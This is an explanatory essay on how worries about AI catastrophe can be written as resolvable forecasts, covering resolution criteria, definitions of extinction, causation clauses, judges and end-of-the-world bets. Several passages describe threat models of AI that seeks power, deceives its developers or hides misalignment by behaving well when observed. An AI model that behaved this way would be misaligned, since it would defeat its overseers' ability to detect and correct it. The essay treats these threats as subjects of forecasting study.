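# Which catastrophic AI worries can be stated as resolvable predictions and which cannot

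## What makes a worry about AI a resolvable prediction

Many people, including some who build artificial intelligence (AI), fear that it will cause a catastrophe. Some fear that a terrorist will get a chatbot's help with a virus, others that a machine will escape its owners' control, and others that the economy will no longer need people. Skeptics often ask for a prediction that someone could later check. Some of these worries are easy to state that way. For others, the checkable version describes something that hardly anyone feared.

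A resolvable prediction is a claim about the future with a deadline and criteria clear enough that people who disagree now would later agree on whether it came true. "AI will end badly" does not qualify because it has neither. "Before 2030, AI agents will carry out a cyberattack that leaves a million people without electricity for a day" comes close, but it doesn't specify how much of the work the agents must do themselves or who judges the outcome. Forecasters put such details in resolution criteria, which specify the event, threshold, cause, source of facts, deadline and judge.

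### The main worries

Most of the fears fall under eight headings, which overlap.

- Misuse: people use AI to do deliberate harm on a large scale, for example to make a biological weapon or to break into the computers that run hospitals and power grids.
- Large accidents: an AI system fails, without anyone meaning harm, in a place where failure kills many people or wrecks something everyone depends on.
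- AI that seeks power or deceives: a system pursues goals its developers never intended, gathers money, computers or influence to serve them, and hides what it is doing.
- Concentration of power: a government, a company or a handful of people use AI to replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation rulers have always needed, and nobody can check them any more.
- Gradual disempowerment: people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them there, without any single decisive event.
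- Lock-in: a bad set of values becomes permanent because AI keeps it in place.
- Suffering of digital minds: some AI systems turn out to be capable of suffering, and their owners run them in enormous numbers.
- Extinction: every human being dies.

Some of these worries are routes to harm and some are outcomes. Misuse and power-seeking AI, for example, are routes that could both lead to extinction. A threat model describes who or what acts, by what route, and with what result. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so lock-in would count. Two people can give the same probability of extinction but expect quite different things next year because their threat models differ. This is one reason why comparing their probabilities does so little to resolve their disagreements.

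### Falsifiable in principle, resolvable in practice

The demand for checkable claims goes back to the philosophy of science. Karl Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, proposed rules to keep scientific statements falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could conflict with them. Einstein's general relativity met this standard because it implied that the sun bends passing starlight by a particular amount, which Arthur Eddington could measure during the eclipse of 1919. Popper thought Freud's psychoanalysis did not meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts his example that a Freudian could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dives in to save it.

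A claim is falsifiable if some conceivable observation would contradict it. Take the claim that the first AI far more intelligent than people will kill everyone within a year of its release. It is falsifiable, because one survivor a year and a day after the release would contradict it. But it is far from resolvable, because nobody knows when that year will begin, and if the claim is true, nobody will be left to confirm it.

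Even when everyone would survive to check a claim, refuting it is harder in practice than in logic. Popper conceded that no one can conclusively disprove a theory, because its defenders can always call the results unreliable or the discrepancy merely apparent. Defenders of Newton used both arguments against Einstein. The remedy is to agree on the rules early. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes his demand that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand" and his comparison of scientists to a jury. Jurors hear evidence under fixed rules and agree on a statement of fact, which a later court may still overturn. Forecasters do much the same when they name in advance who will judge a prediction and what source will be used.

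A jury may fail to agree on whether a prediction came true. Suppose a developer publishes a log in which an AI system gives a false account of its own actions. One juror might call this deception and another a malfunction. They can't use the log to settle whether this was deception unless they agreed beforehand on what would count as deception.

A worry that fails these tests may still be true. Popper never held that unfalsifiable claims were meaningless, and as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he gave Copernicus's sun-centered universe as a theory that at first yielded no predictions anyone could test and later did. (Whether a theory that predicts only the final outcome can be tested at all is a separate dispute.)

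### An early attempt to sort AI predictions

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, brought Popper's standard to AI. They counted every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction and divided the statements into four types:

| Type | Their example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines and outcomes | An AI will pass the Turing test by 2000 | The date passes and no AI has done it |
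| Scenarios | Human-level AI that is cheap and easy to copy will cause mass unemployment | Such an AI exists and ordinary people keep their jobs |
| Plans | Scanning a human brain and simulating the scan will produce AI | Someone carries out the plan and it fails |
| Issues and metastatements | Generic AIs will have certain, potentially dangerous, behaviors | Many AIs lack the behaviors, if people can agree which AIs are "generic" |

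Skeptics usually ask for the first type, but most catastrophic worries belong to the second or fourth. "If developers build systems that outthink them, and cannot inspect those systems' goals, they will lose control" is a scenario that stays untested until somebody meets the condition.

Popper's view of prediction partly supports a worried researcher who says what would happen under some condition but declines to name a year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that natural science mostly makes conditional predictions of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". He thought long-range unconditional prophecies work only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, such as the solar system, where astronomers can date eclipses. Human society is not such a system. But conditional predictions about a loss of control over AI are harder to test than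 those in physics, because a physicist can create the condition in a laboratory as often as necessary, while nobody wants to cause a loss of control to test a prediction.

### What a deadline changes

"Some day an AI will kill a million people" could be confirmed but never refuted, because if it hasn't happened yet, it could still happen later. The claim has the same form as "unicorns exist", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as an example of a statement that no one can definitively show to be false, since someone who fails to find a unicorn in one place could still find one somewhere else.

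A single event would refute the skeptic's claim that "AI will never do that," but no number of years without one can prove it. Armstrong and colleagues quote a Boeing engineer who said of the 247, a plane that held ten people, "There will never be a bigger plane built." Without a deadline, only the skeptic can be proved wrong, because the worried party can always ask for more time. If both claims include a deadline, such as "before 2035," either side can be proved wrong.

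Someone may fear what will happen once AI surpasses people but have no idea when that will be. Adding a deadline turns this worry into a stronger claim than the person believes. If the deadline is 2035 and no catastrophe happens by then, the dated claim is false, but the worry is unaffected. A fairer method is to give probabilities for several dates, such as 10% by 2040 and 25% by 2060, so that years without a catastrophe count as evidence. If none has happened by 2040 and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the probability of one by 2060 must fall to (0.25 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 17%.

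The deadline should also be near enough for forecasters to learn from the result. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 forecasts of when AI would match humans, drawn from a collection covering 1950 to 2012. More than a third predicted that this would happen 15 to 25 years after the forecast. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Forecasts that had already failed looked much like those still open. Armstrong and colleagues connect these results with research finding that experts do badly when they get no feedback. A claim with a deadline twenty years away is resolvable in principle, but the forecaster will make many more forecasts before learning whether the first was right.

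### Why probabilities need a set

Careful forecasts of catastrophe are usually probabilities, and one outcome does not refute a probability. Suppose a worried forecaster gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe before 2035 and a skeptic gives 1%. If none happens, that result favors the skeptic by only 99 to 90, because the skeptic gave it a 99% chance and the worried forecaster gave it 90%. This should change hardly anyone's mind. A catastrophe would favor the worried forecaster by ten to one, which is much stronger evidence, but it would not refute the skeptic's forecast, because events with a 1% chance sometimes happen.

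Probability forecasts are easier to test in large numbers. Suppose the worried forecaster gives 10% to each of a hundred unrelated events. If the forecasts are right, about ten should happen, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. If thirty happen, the forecasts were much too low. If none happens, they were almost certainly too high, since the chance of a hundred misses in a row was 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Even that run wouldn't strictly contradict the forecasts, so somebody has to decide in advance how improbable a run must be to count as a failure. Popper thought science needed such decisions anyway, because people who insist on strict disproof will never learn from experience how wrong they are.

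Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, the events they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Calibration is only part of skill, because one perfectly calibrated forecaster can be more informative than another. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, illustrates this with the Brier score. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.5. A forecaster who is 80% confident and right 80% of the time scores 0.32, roughly the middle of the field in the forecasting tournament AI Impacts was describing. One who is 93% confident and right 93% of the time scores 0.132, close to the best superforecasters, the generalists with outstanding records on short-term questions.

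Forecasts of seemingly unique events can be tested by scoring many of them together. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes doing this with hundreds of "allegedly unique events", such as Brexit or a Greek exit from the eurozone. The best forecasters were pretty well calibrated across the whole set. Tetlock was testing the objection that a unique event has no probability at all. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) trace this objection to John Stuart Mill and Keynes, and contrast it with the view that every event is unique in some way, so its probability depends on which other events one groups it with.

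This is good evidence that one-off political events belong in a set, but it applies only partly to AI catastrophe. Extinction can happen at most once, so the set must contain other questions, and a good record of forecasting eurozone exits may or may not extend to an event without precedent. The outcomes of AI questions also tend to be correlated, because many depend on how fast the technology advances, so a hundred of them may provide no more information than a dozen unrelated ones.

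### Five questions to ask of a worry

Deadlines and sets deal with part of the problem. Five questions cover the rest of it:

1. Would people who disagree now agree later whether it happened?
2. Can anyone get the evidence?
3. Does the answer come while it is still useful?
4. Does a truthful answer pay?
5. Does the checkable version still contain what people feared?

People can disagree about whether a prediction came true even when it concerns public events and a fixed date. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues broke them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them. The volunteers made 531 assessments, rating the statement true or weakly true in 42% of them and false or weakly false in 46%. In another 11%, the volunteer could not classify the statement. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned found 102 of 108 predictions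 correct, and 127 of 147. Nobody had written resolution criteria in 1999, so each side could interpret the predictions in its own way.

The evidence needed to resolve a prediction may exist only where outsiders cannot reach it, such as in a company's internal logs or an intelligence agency's files. Predictions about hidden misalignment are even harder to resolve. An AI with hidden misalignment has goals its developers did not intend but behaves well under observation, so if the worry is right, ordinary observation will find nothing wrong.

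Problems with timing and incentives are most severe for the largest worries. An answer that arrives in 2100 is too late to help a legislator voting this year, so forecasters look for indicators, which are earlier events whose outcomes should change their estimate of the distant one. Forecasters also need an incentive to report what they believe, usually money or reputation. Neither would be worth much after human extinction, so bets on extinction need unusual terms. A company that has to report whether its own product is dangerous has a more ordinary incentive to understate the danger.

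Operationalizing a worry, that is, replacing it with something observable that stands for it, can lose part of the original meaning. Armstrong and colleagues recommend extracting a falsifiable claim from even the most philosophical argument. In one of their examples, the philosopher John Lucas argues from Gödel's theorem that AI is impossible, and they extract the testable claim that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs. Confirming that claim would not support Lucas's conclusion.

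Armstrong and colleagues find a similar gap in a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro on AI "drives" toward self-protection and acquiring resources. They consider it nearly certain that an AI could develop such drives, but think the stronger claim, that it very likely would, needs further assumptions. A single example would establish the weaker claim but give little support to the stronger one. Worried people can slip from the weaker claim to the stronger one, and skeptics can refute the stronger claim and act as though they had also refuted the weaker one. Armstrong and colleagues warn against doing either on purpose and recommend looking for the most reasonable falsifiable version of a claim, whichever side it helps.

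The blackout prediction does fairly well on all five questions. Utility records would show how many people lost power and for how long, so someone would need to judge only how much of the work AI agents did. Investigators could get the logs, though they might take months to publish their findings. The answer would be known by 2030, with time left to protect other grids, and the winner of a bet could collect. The prediction does omit part of the worry, since a million people losing power for a day is frightening but much less severe than the simultaneous failure of many systems that some people have in mind.

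Lock-in, the worry that a bad order will begin and never end, is hard to state as a resolvable prediction. People who grew up under the locked-in values might think them excellent and deny that anything had gone wrong. The evidence can never be complete, because a bad order that hasn't begun might still begin, and no length of rule can prove that one will never end. An answer would be useful only before the order was entrenched, and afterwards those in charge might not let anyone collect on a correct prediction. One could ask instead whether a government that uses AI to police dissent will stay in power for 25 years, which anyone could check. But Franco ruled Spain for longer than that without AI, and his regime still ended, so even a yes wouldn't show that the new regime was permanent.

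## Writing the resolution criteria

Every choice in the resolution criteria, including the event and who judges it, affects which disasters will count. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) made these choices in *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which has run most of the large studies of AI risk forecasting. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters what events would change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, and wrote 75 questions from the answers. For each question, they compared how much of the original meaning each version kept, which odd cases would make it resolve wrongly, how practical it would be to resolve, and how much a forecaster would have to keep in mind. They never finished some of the questions, including one about a world so full of misinformation that it descends into violence.

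### Event and threshold

Deaths are the easiest event to agree on, but they come late. An AI system's behavior, such as deceiving its developer, may give an earlier warning, but people have to interpret it. A government's reaction is documented, though it may depend more on politics than on the danger.

A question can also list several events and resolve yes if any of them happens. One expert whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed feared that AI would leave many people "locked out of control of their own destiny", and that the response would be inadequate. The finished question resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of five things on a large scale: freeze people's assets, keep them from voting, restrict their movement, cut off their internet access, or bar them from certain homes or jobs. The list covers much more of the fear than any one item would. But a forecaster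 has to estimate five probabilities instead of one, and the question omits the expert's fear of an inadequate response.

The thresholds in this question are based on comparisons with ordinary life. To meet the voting threshold, AI systems must keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, which is twice the share of Americans who can't vote because of a felony conviction. Without such a comparison, a writer may set a threshold that bureaucracy already exceeds.

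A low threshold gives forecasters an answer sooner, but an ordinary accident may cross it. If the threshold is so high that only a real catastrophe counts, the answer may come too late to be useful. McCaslin and colleagues also adjusted thresholds to avoid questions with nearly certain answers, since forecasters learn little from them. Such adjustments can move the threshold away from what the expert feared.

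### Four definitions of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which it ran in 2022 with 169 participants. McCaslin and colleagues used the same definition. FRI has used two lower thresholds in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), its repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes both: the death of more than 10% of people within five years, and a single event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage.

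Another definition comes from a 2017 bet between Caplan, a skeptical economist, and Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who fears that it will soon end the world. Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* prints the terms. The world has not ended if any "biological humans" are left on the Earth's surface. If none are left, Yudkowsky is right only if artificial general intelligence (AGI) outside human control is also using most of the resources in space that humanity could have had, for things of little humane value.

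| Definition | A disaster that would not count | What might count by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left, with AI a proximate cause | AI takes over the world and keeps a million people captive | Nearly everyone chooses to move their mind into a computer, and the judge counts only bodies |
| AI causes the death of more than 10% of people within five years | An AI-designed virus kills 500 million | Leaders choose to fight a nuclear war in which AI merely helps pick targets |
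| AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | AI helps a general seize power without bloodshed | Share prices fall for a day after a new AI model comes out |
| No biological humans are left on the surface, and AGI has taken humanity's resources | AI kills everyone except the people of one village | People live happily as software, but the judge sees little humane value in what the AGI does with the universe |

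The thresholds range from 50 deaths to ten percent of the world's population, which is more than 800 million people. A single airliner crash caused by an AI system could meet the lowest threshold, but it would be little evidence about the risk of extinction. The damage figure also needs a definition. In January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model. A careless judge could count that loss as damage caused by AI, though hardly anyone would call it a catastrophe.

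Resolution criteria that use the 10% definition should specify whether ordinary deaths count. About 60 million people die in a normal year, which adds up to nearly 4% of the world's population every five years. A catastrophe that killed an extra 1% of people each year for thirty years might never reach 10% in any five-year period.

All four definitions favor outcomes that someone could count. FRI later tried to include an "unrecoverable dystopia" in a definition but gave up because it found no satisfactory criteria. Yudkowsky accepted a definition much narrower than his worry. He wrote in the terms of the bet that his concern is the cosmic resources, yet Caplan would win if a single village survived.

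### What "caused by AI" requires

Suppose an army uses an AI system to watch a border. The system misclassifies a military exercise as an invasion, an officer believes it and orders a strike, and the war that follows kills two million people. Whether those deaths count as caused by AI depends on how the resolution criteria define causation.

FRI's clause for extinction includes any event that would have been extremely unlikely "but for" the substantial involvement of AI in the year before it. If the same standard applied to smaller disasters, it would include the border war and a terrorist attack with a virus that the terrorists could not have made without a chatbot. This suits people who worry about misuse as well as those who worry about machines acting alone. But nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, and the one-year limit creates odd exceptions. If the terrorists stored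 the virus for two years before using it, a judge might have to exclude the attack.

A "but for" test also becomes easier to pass as AI spreads. Some LEAP forecasters argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Once every army, hospital and power company relies on AI, resolution will depend mostly on how "substantial" is interpreted.

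Manifold, a site where users bet play money, has a much stricter clause in its question *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths*. The question excludes deaths from human decisions in which AI was only a tool, with war as an example. The border war would probably not count, since an officer ordered the strike. The question also excludes incidents whose operators knew of the risk and ignored it. Strangely, this means that if a company warned in its own safety report that its system might kill people, and the system then did, the deaths might not count.

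A causal clause can also depend on what people intended. In McCaslin and colleagues' question about AI killing more than a million people, a panel of experts must find that nobody in nominal control of the system intended the deaths. The border war would probably meet this condition, since the officer meant to stop an invasion. Caplan and Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in their bet. Caplan wins if someone uses an AGI under their control to end the world in the particular way they want, but not if someone builds an AGI and lets it loose, thinking this a great idea.

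Leaving out the clause that links the harm to AI is worse than choosing either extreme. One expert feared that powerful AI systems would wreck democracies and other institutions. The finished question requires that an advanced AI exist by 2030 and that one of several social declines occur, such as two million more people living under autocratic rule than before. It doesn't require the AI to cause the decline, so a coup in one small country could meet the second condition.

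### Sources and deadlines

Official statistics are the hardest to dispute, but they include only what somebody reports. LEAP's question about cybercrime, for example, uses losses reported to the FBI, which may leave out a ransom that a company pays quietly. News organizations are faster and cover more kinds of events, but reporters often can't tell how much of an attack an AI carried out.

Resolution criteria that rely on a database of AI incidents also depend on someone's judgment about what goes into it. The OECD's *U.S. Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Model Disrupt South Korea's Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026), an entry in one such database, classifies a US restriction on an AI model as an "AI Hazard" because losing access to the model could plausibly lead to harm. According to a label on the entry, an AI wrote this explanation. Anyone who measured the danger of AI by counting the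 hazards in this database would therefore include a government's attempt to reduce that danger.

A source may also disappear before the deadline. The bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky, which adjusts for inflation, provides for a replacement if the government's price index ends or becomes "totally bogus".

The deadline for an event should be separate from the date on which someone decides whether it happened, because investigations take time. One of McCaslin and colleagues' questions asks whether the United States will be in an AI race with another country by 2040, and historians have until 2060 to reach a consensus. The dates in the heading and the criteria should also match. Two questions in the same collection have 2027 as their resolution year, but their criteria run to 2030, so forecasters who read only the heading would consider too short a period.

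### Judges and resolution councils

For many AI worries no dataset exists, so a person has to decide whether the prediction came true. For one question, McCaslin and colleagues made the interpretability researcher Chris Olah the judge of whether researchers had made unusually good progress in understanding how language models work. Another question resolves yes if Joe Carlsmith, who had defined a dangerous kind of planning AI, says he is at least 90% confident that one exists. A judge like this knows what the terms were supposed to mean. But judges can change their minds, and a question that depends on one person needs a substitute judge, which in Carlsmith's case is a panel of experts.

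The judge may be one of the bettors. In Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wins if the world economy is at least four times its 2024 size, or at most half of it, in any year up to 2044. Caplan decides whether either condition was plausibly met. The bettors chose judgment over official statistics because the statistics might omit things like factories that AI systems run in space for their own purposes. Caplan named three people to replace him, in order, if he or Karnofsky dies or becomes incapacitated. The arrangement works only because Karnofsky trusts Caplan, so it would be a poor model for a question that thousands of strangers bet on.

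A resolution council is a group that agrees in advance to give its best estimate when no other source exists. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that Open Philanthropy commissioned, uses one for questions such as what share of GDP will go to salaries in 2040. A council can combine incomplete data and handle cases that the question writer did not foresee. But forecasters then have to predict what the council will think, which may differ from what is true.

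A council is most useful when evidence exists but nobody has put it together. The same list includes a question about how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI, though its writers expected that China would probably not tell the council. They also proposed asking how much risk of extinction or permanent takeover comes from the first training run ten times the size of GPT-4's, but noted that using a council there would rather defeat the point, because its members might know no more than the forecasters. If a dangerous system happened to do no harm, a council could only guess how dangerous it had been.

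Judges also need a rule for missing evidence. Under the Caplan–Yudkowsky terms, the world has not ended if people still seem to be walking around and nobody definitely knows of any AGI, even if an AGI might be deceiving everyone. This rule is sensible for a bet on extinction, but in a question about AI deception it would make judges resolve the question "no" whenever the deception succeeded.

### A restriction that came three days late

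In a survey that closed on June 10, 2026, LEAP asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

Something very similar happened two days later. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, alongside Mythos, a version without the safeguards, for trusted organizations. On June 12 the US government banned foreigners from using either model because the models could carry out cyberattacks. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, Anthropic then cut off everyone because it could not tell citizens from foreigners, and it did not restore Fable 5 until July 1. The government order had kept a leading model from the public for more than two weeks, but the Forecasting Research Institute did not count it because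 the models were already out.

That decision follows the criteria, and the distinction matters because stopping a model before release requires officials to examine it while only its developer has it, whereas a ban can follow the first alarming report. But the result makes forecasters who expected early intervention look more wrong than they were. Manifold's *Will OpenAI delay OR withdraw a model release* quotes an Axios report that officials had already asked Anthropic to hold the models back, and turned to export controls when it refused.

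Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go only to approved partners at first. This time officials acted before the release, but they requested the limits rather than ordering them. OpenAI complied, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that the government had lifted the limits after testing the model. The Forecasting Research Institute said it would watch whether the government's actions on GPT-5.6 met its criteria. Question writers should specify whether "restricting" a release includes making a request that a company feels unable to refuse.

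Manifold questions written after the June 12 directive differ on whether a restriction counts if the government requested it but did not legally require it. One question, about OpenAI delaying or withdrawing a model, is to be resolved according to its "spirit" and credible media reports, so a delay after a government request would count. Another, *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model*, covers both released and unreleased models but requires a legal order. If OpenAI held a model back because a government agency found a problem with it, that would not count unless the law required it. The limited release of GPT-5.6 would probably resolve the first question as yes and the second as no.

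### How questions go wrong

Long criteria have errors of their own. In the question that requires a legal order, the list of events that do not qualify includes restrictions lifted within 72 hours, with a note in the same entry that these "still count". Another exclusion depends on the date the question was created, but the author left a placeholder where the date should be. Either error could start the kind of argument that the long list was meant to prevent.

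Vague questions fail because they leave key terms undefined. Manifold's *If AGI turns out to be a disaster* lists job losses, misinformation and poor safety rules among the possible main causes, and leaves the choice to a consensus of authoritative sources, but it doesn't define a disaster. If unemployment doubled and medicine improved greatly, those sources would disagree about whether a disaster had happened.

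An event can meet the resolution criteria without being the kind of event the question was meant to detect. An expert told McCaslin and colleagues about a warning sign in which an AI system does something deceptive after deployment and an investigation finds that this was no mistake. The finished question also resolves "yes" if a leading lab publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively, even in a harmless laboratory test. Because this criterion depends on public reports, the most candid lab would be the most likely to trigger a "yes", while a lab that published nothing would help keep the answer at "no".

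### Questions written by machines

Writing good criteria takes so much work that several groups have tried to automate it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by the company FutureSearch. Given 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, AI agents searched the web and proposed 14,073 rough questions. Other agents added precise criteria, and others rejected any question that looked ambiguous, trivial or hard to resolve. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions were left, about one in nine of the rough questions.

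A human forecaster then checked a random 100 of them and found three that nobody could properly resolve. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions are verifiable. On Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions, about 8% end without a valid answer. With a sample of 100, the system's true failure rate could be anywhere from 1.1% to 8.4%, so it may not be better than Metaculus, but it at least roughly matches careful human writers on this measure. All three failures were due to missing data. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection in one case, and in the other two the named source didn't publish the required figures.

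The system easily produces questions about whether an institution will take a particular step by a certain date, or whether an official number will pass a threshold, such as whether US regulators will approve a certain eye drop or whether the year's measles cases will reach 2,000. All were due to resolve by the end of 2025, about three months after the system wrote them. Regulation and policy was the largest of the twelve topics, with 22.5% of the questions, and none of the topics was AI.

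Answers were hardest to establish when the evidence was in a searchable database or when something obscure had not happened. Everyone would hear about a United States attack on Greenland, so a lack of reports is good evidence that there hasn't been one, but it is much weaker evidence that Italy hasn't invited bids for an undersea cable. An AI killing a million people would likewise be widely reported, while an AI could mislead its developers inside a company's own computers without the public hearing about it.

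The system also starts from events already in the news. Bosse and colleagues suggest applying it to AI development and biosecurity, which could produce many useful questions about laws, spending and reported incidents. A person would still have to decide whether any of them captured what somebody feared.

### One worry in three drafts

Suppose someone says, "AI will drag us into a war that nobody wants." A first attempt might be:

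> Will AI start a war before 2035?

This gains a deadline, and anyone can understand it. It loses the part about a war nobody wants, so a dictator who used AI to plan an invasion might count. People could also disagree about almost any war, since armies already use AI to find targets and propagandists use it to make fake videos. The next draft specifies the event and the threshold:

> Before January 1, 2035, will an error by an AI system lead one state to attack another, with at least 1,000 deaths in the fighting within a year?

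The planned invasion no longer counts, and the word "error" restores some of the original fear. But civil wars are gone, and so is a war that stops at 900 deaths. A false alarm that an officer catches in time doesn't count either, though it might be the best warning anyone gets. And nobody has the job of deciding what led to the attack, so a government that regretted starting a war could blame its software. A third draft deals with that:

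> Before January 1, 2035, will one state attack another because of a false AI output, with at least 1,000 deaths in the fighting within a year? The Uppsala Conflict Data Program supplies the death count. Three named historians decide by January 1, 2038 whether the attack would probably not have happened without the output. The answer is no if those who ordered the attack knew the output was false, or if the historians find too little evidence. If a historian dies or resigns, the other two choose a replacement.

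Now a leader can't use a false alarm as a pretext, and investigators have at least three years to get the documents. Two people who disagree about AI could probably both accept the verdict. But armies keep secrets, so a "no" might mean only that an army hid what happened, and a nuclear war might leave no historians to judge the question. The criteria also exclude a war in which the AI's warning was accurate but left leaders only four minutes to respond, although some people fear that kind of haste more than errors.

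## Betting on a catastrophe the winner may not survive

Two people who agree on resolution criteria can bet, and people exaggerate less when it costs them money. But suppose a pessimist bets $100 at even odds that AI will kill everyone by 2030. The pessimist pays $100 if everyone survives, but if everyone dies, nobody is left to pay or spend the winnings. The pessimist can only lose, however likely extinction is, so refusing this bet isn't evidence of insincerity. Scoring rules, the formulas that reward forecasters once an outcome is known, have the same problem.

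### Paying the pessimist first

The usual solution is for the optimist to pay the pessimist at the start, and for the pessimist to pay back more if the world survives. The pessimist can then spend the money before any catastrophe. The economist Garett Jones, writing for Econlib (2012), called this an "uninsurance policy" because the pessimist collects a premium like an insurer but pays out only if things turn out fine.

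Caplan and Yudkowsky bet on whether AI will end the world by January 1, 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if it has not.

Two later bets involve Greg Colbourn, a supporter of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. In 2024 he thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of killing everyone once it arrived. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) put the annual risk of extinction at one in ten million. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn must transfer €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organization Grilo chooses. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) paid Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation and due on the same date as Yudkowsky's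 $200.

How likely must doom be for the pessimist to gain? Let X be the payment now, Y the repayment, t the number of years, r the annual interest rate after inflation, and p the probability that the world ends in time. Anyone certain to owe Y would have to set aside Y / (1 + r)^t today. The pessimist will owe it only if the world survives, so the expected cost today is (1 − p) × Y / (1 + r)^t. The bet breaks even when this cost equals X, which gives

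p = 1 − X(1 + r)^t / Y

For the 2017 bet, with 13 years to run and interest at 2%, the break-even probability of catastrophe is p = 1 − (100 × 1.02^13) / 200, or about 35%. The pessimist gains on average if the actual probability is higher than that, and the optimist gains if it is lower.

| Bet | Paid now | Owed if the world survives | Years | Break-even at 2% | Break-even at 5% | Interest rate that makes it an even trade with no doom |
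|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 | $200 | 13 | 35% | 6% | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 | 46% | 40% | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn | $250 | $500 | just under 4 | 46% | 40% | about 19% |

Caplan described the 2017 bet as primarily a bet that interest rates would stay below 5.5% after inflation. At that rate, he could have doubled his money without betting.

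These terms suit only people who think doom is both likely and near. In 2017, a pessimist who gave it a 10% chance by 2030 should have offered no more than $144 for Caplan's $100. That is 2.8% a year instead of 2%, a difference a lender might add because a borrower sometimes pays late. The terms of such a bet would therefore barely reflect even a belief as alarming as a 10% chance of human extinction.

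The formula also assumes that the pessimist values a dollar before the catastrophe as much as a dollar in a world that survives. Someone who expects the catastrophe next month has little time to use the money. Colbourn, however, valued early money more, since he thought a donation to PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than one twice as large in 2028. If he was right, he would have gained by his own standards even if he had been certain of survival, so his acceptance of the bet does not imply any minimum probability of doom.

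### Keeping the money and paying it back

A pessimist who is paid early benefits only by spending the money, and may then be unable to repay it. One commenter on Grilo's post objected that Colbourn would have to lock up twice the donation to secure it. If he had €20,000 to lock up, he could have given PauseAI €10,000 himself and still had €10,000 to spend. The prepayment helps only a pessimist who expects to earn the repayment later, or who owns something that is hard to sell now.

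Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 and to sell a rental house if he lost, but he struggled to guarantee payment. He had heard that a court would probably not enforce a contract with the house as collateral. An escrow account would tie up the money, and a cryptocurrency contract would require far more collateral than the debt in case prices crashed. Grilo accepted his word. Grilo calculated that he needed to get at least 60% of the repayment to match the 5% a year after inflation that his investments might have earned, and he expected to get 90%.

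The optimist's distrust of the pessimist's ability to repay can change the terms of a bet more than their disagreement about AI does. Jones suggested that the pessimist repay $2 in twelve years for every $1 received if they can offer collateral, and perhaps $4 if they can't. If the sums are adjusted for inflation and interest is 2%, the probability of doom at which the pessimist breaks even rises from 37% to 68%. A pessimist who put that probability at 50% would accept the first offer and refuse the second.

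Another difficulty is that people will risk a small stake such as $100 for reasons that have little to do with what they believe. The best-known bet on AI doom, between Yudkowsky and Caplan, was partly a joke. Yudkowsky explained in a comment on Caplan's post that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump's election. Caplan kept winning his bets, so Yudkowsky asked to bet him that the world would end, hoping to exploit the winning streak. He warned that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance".

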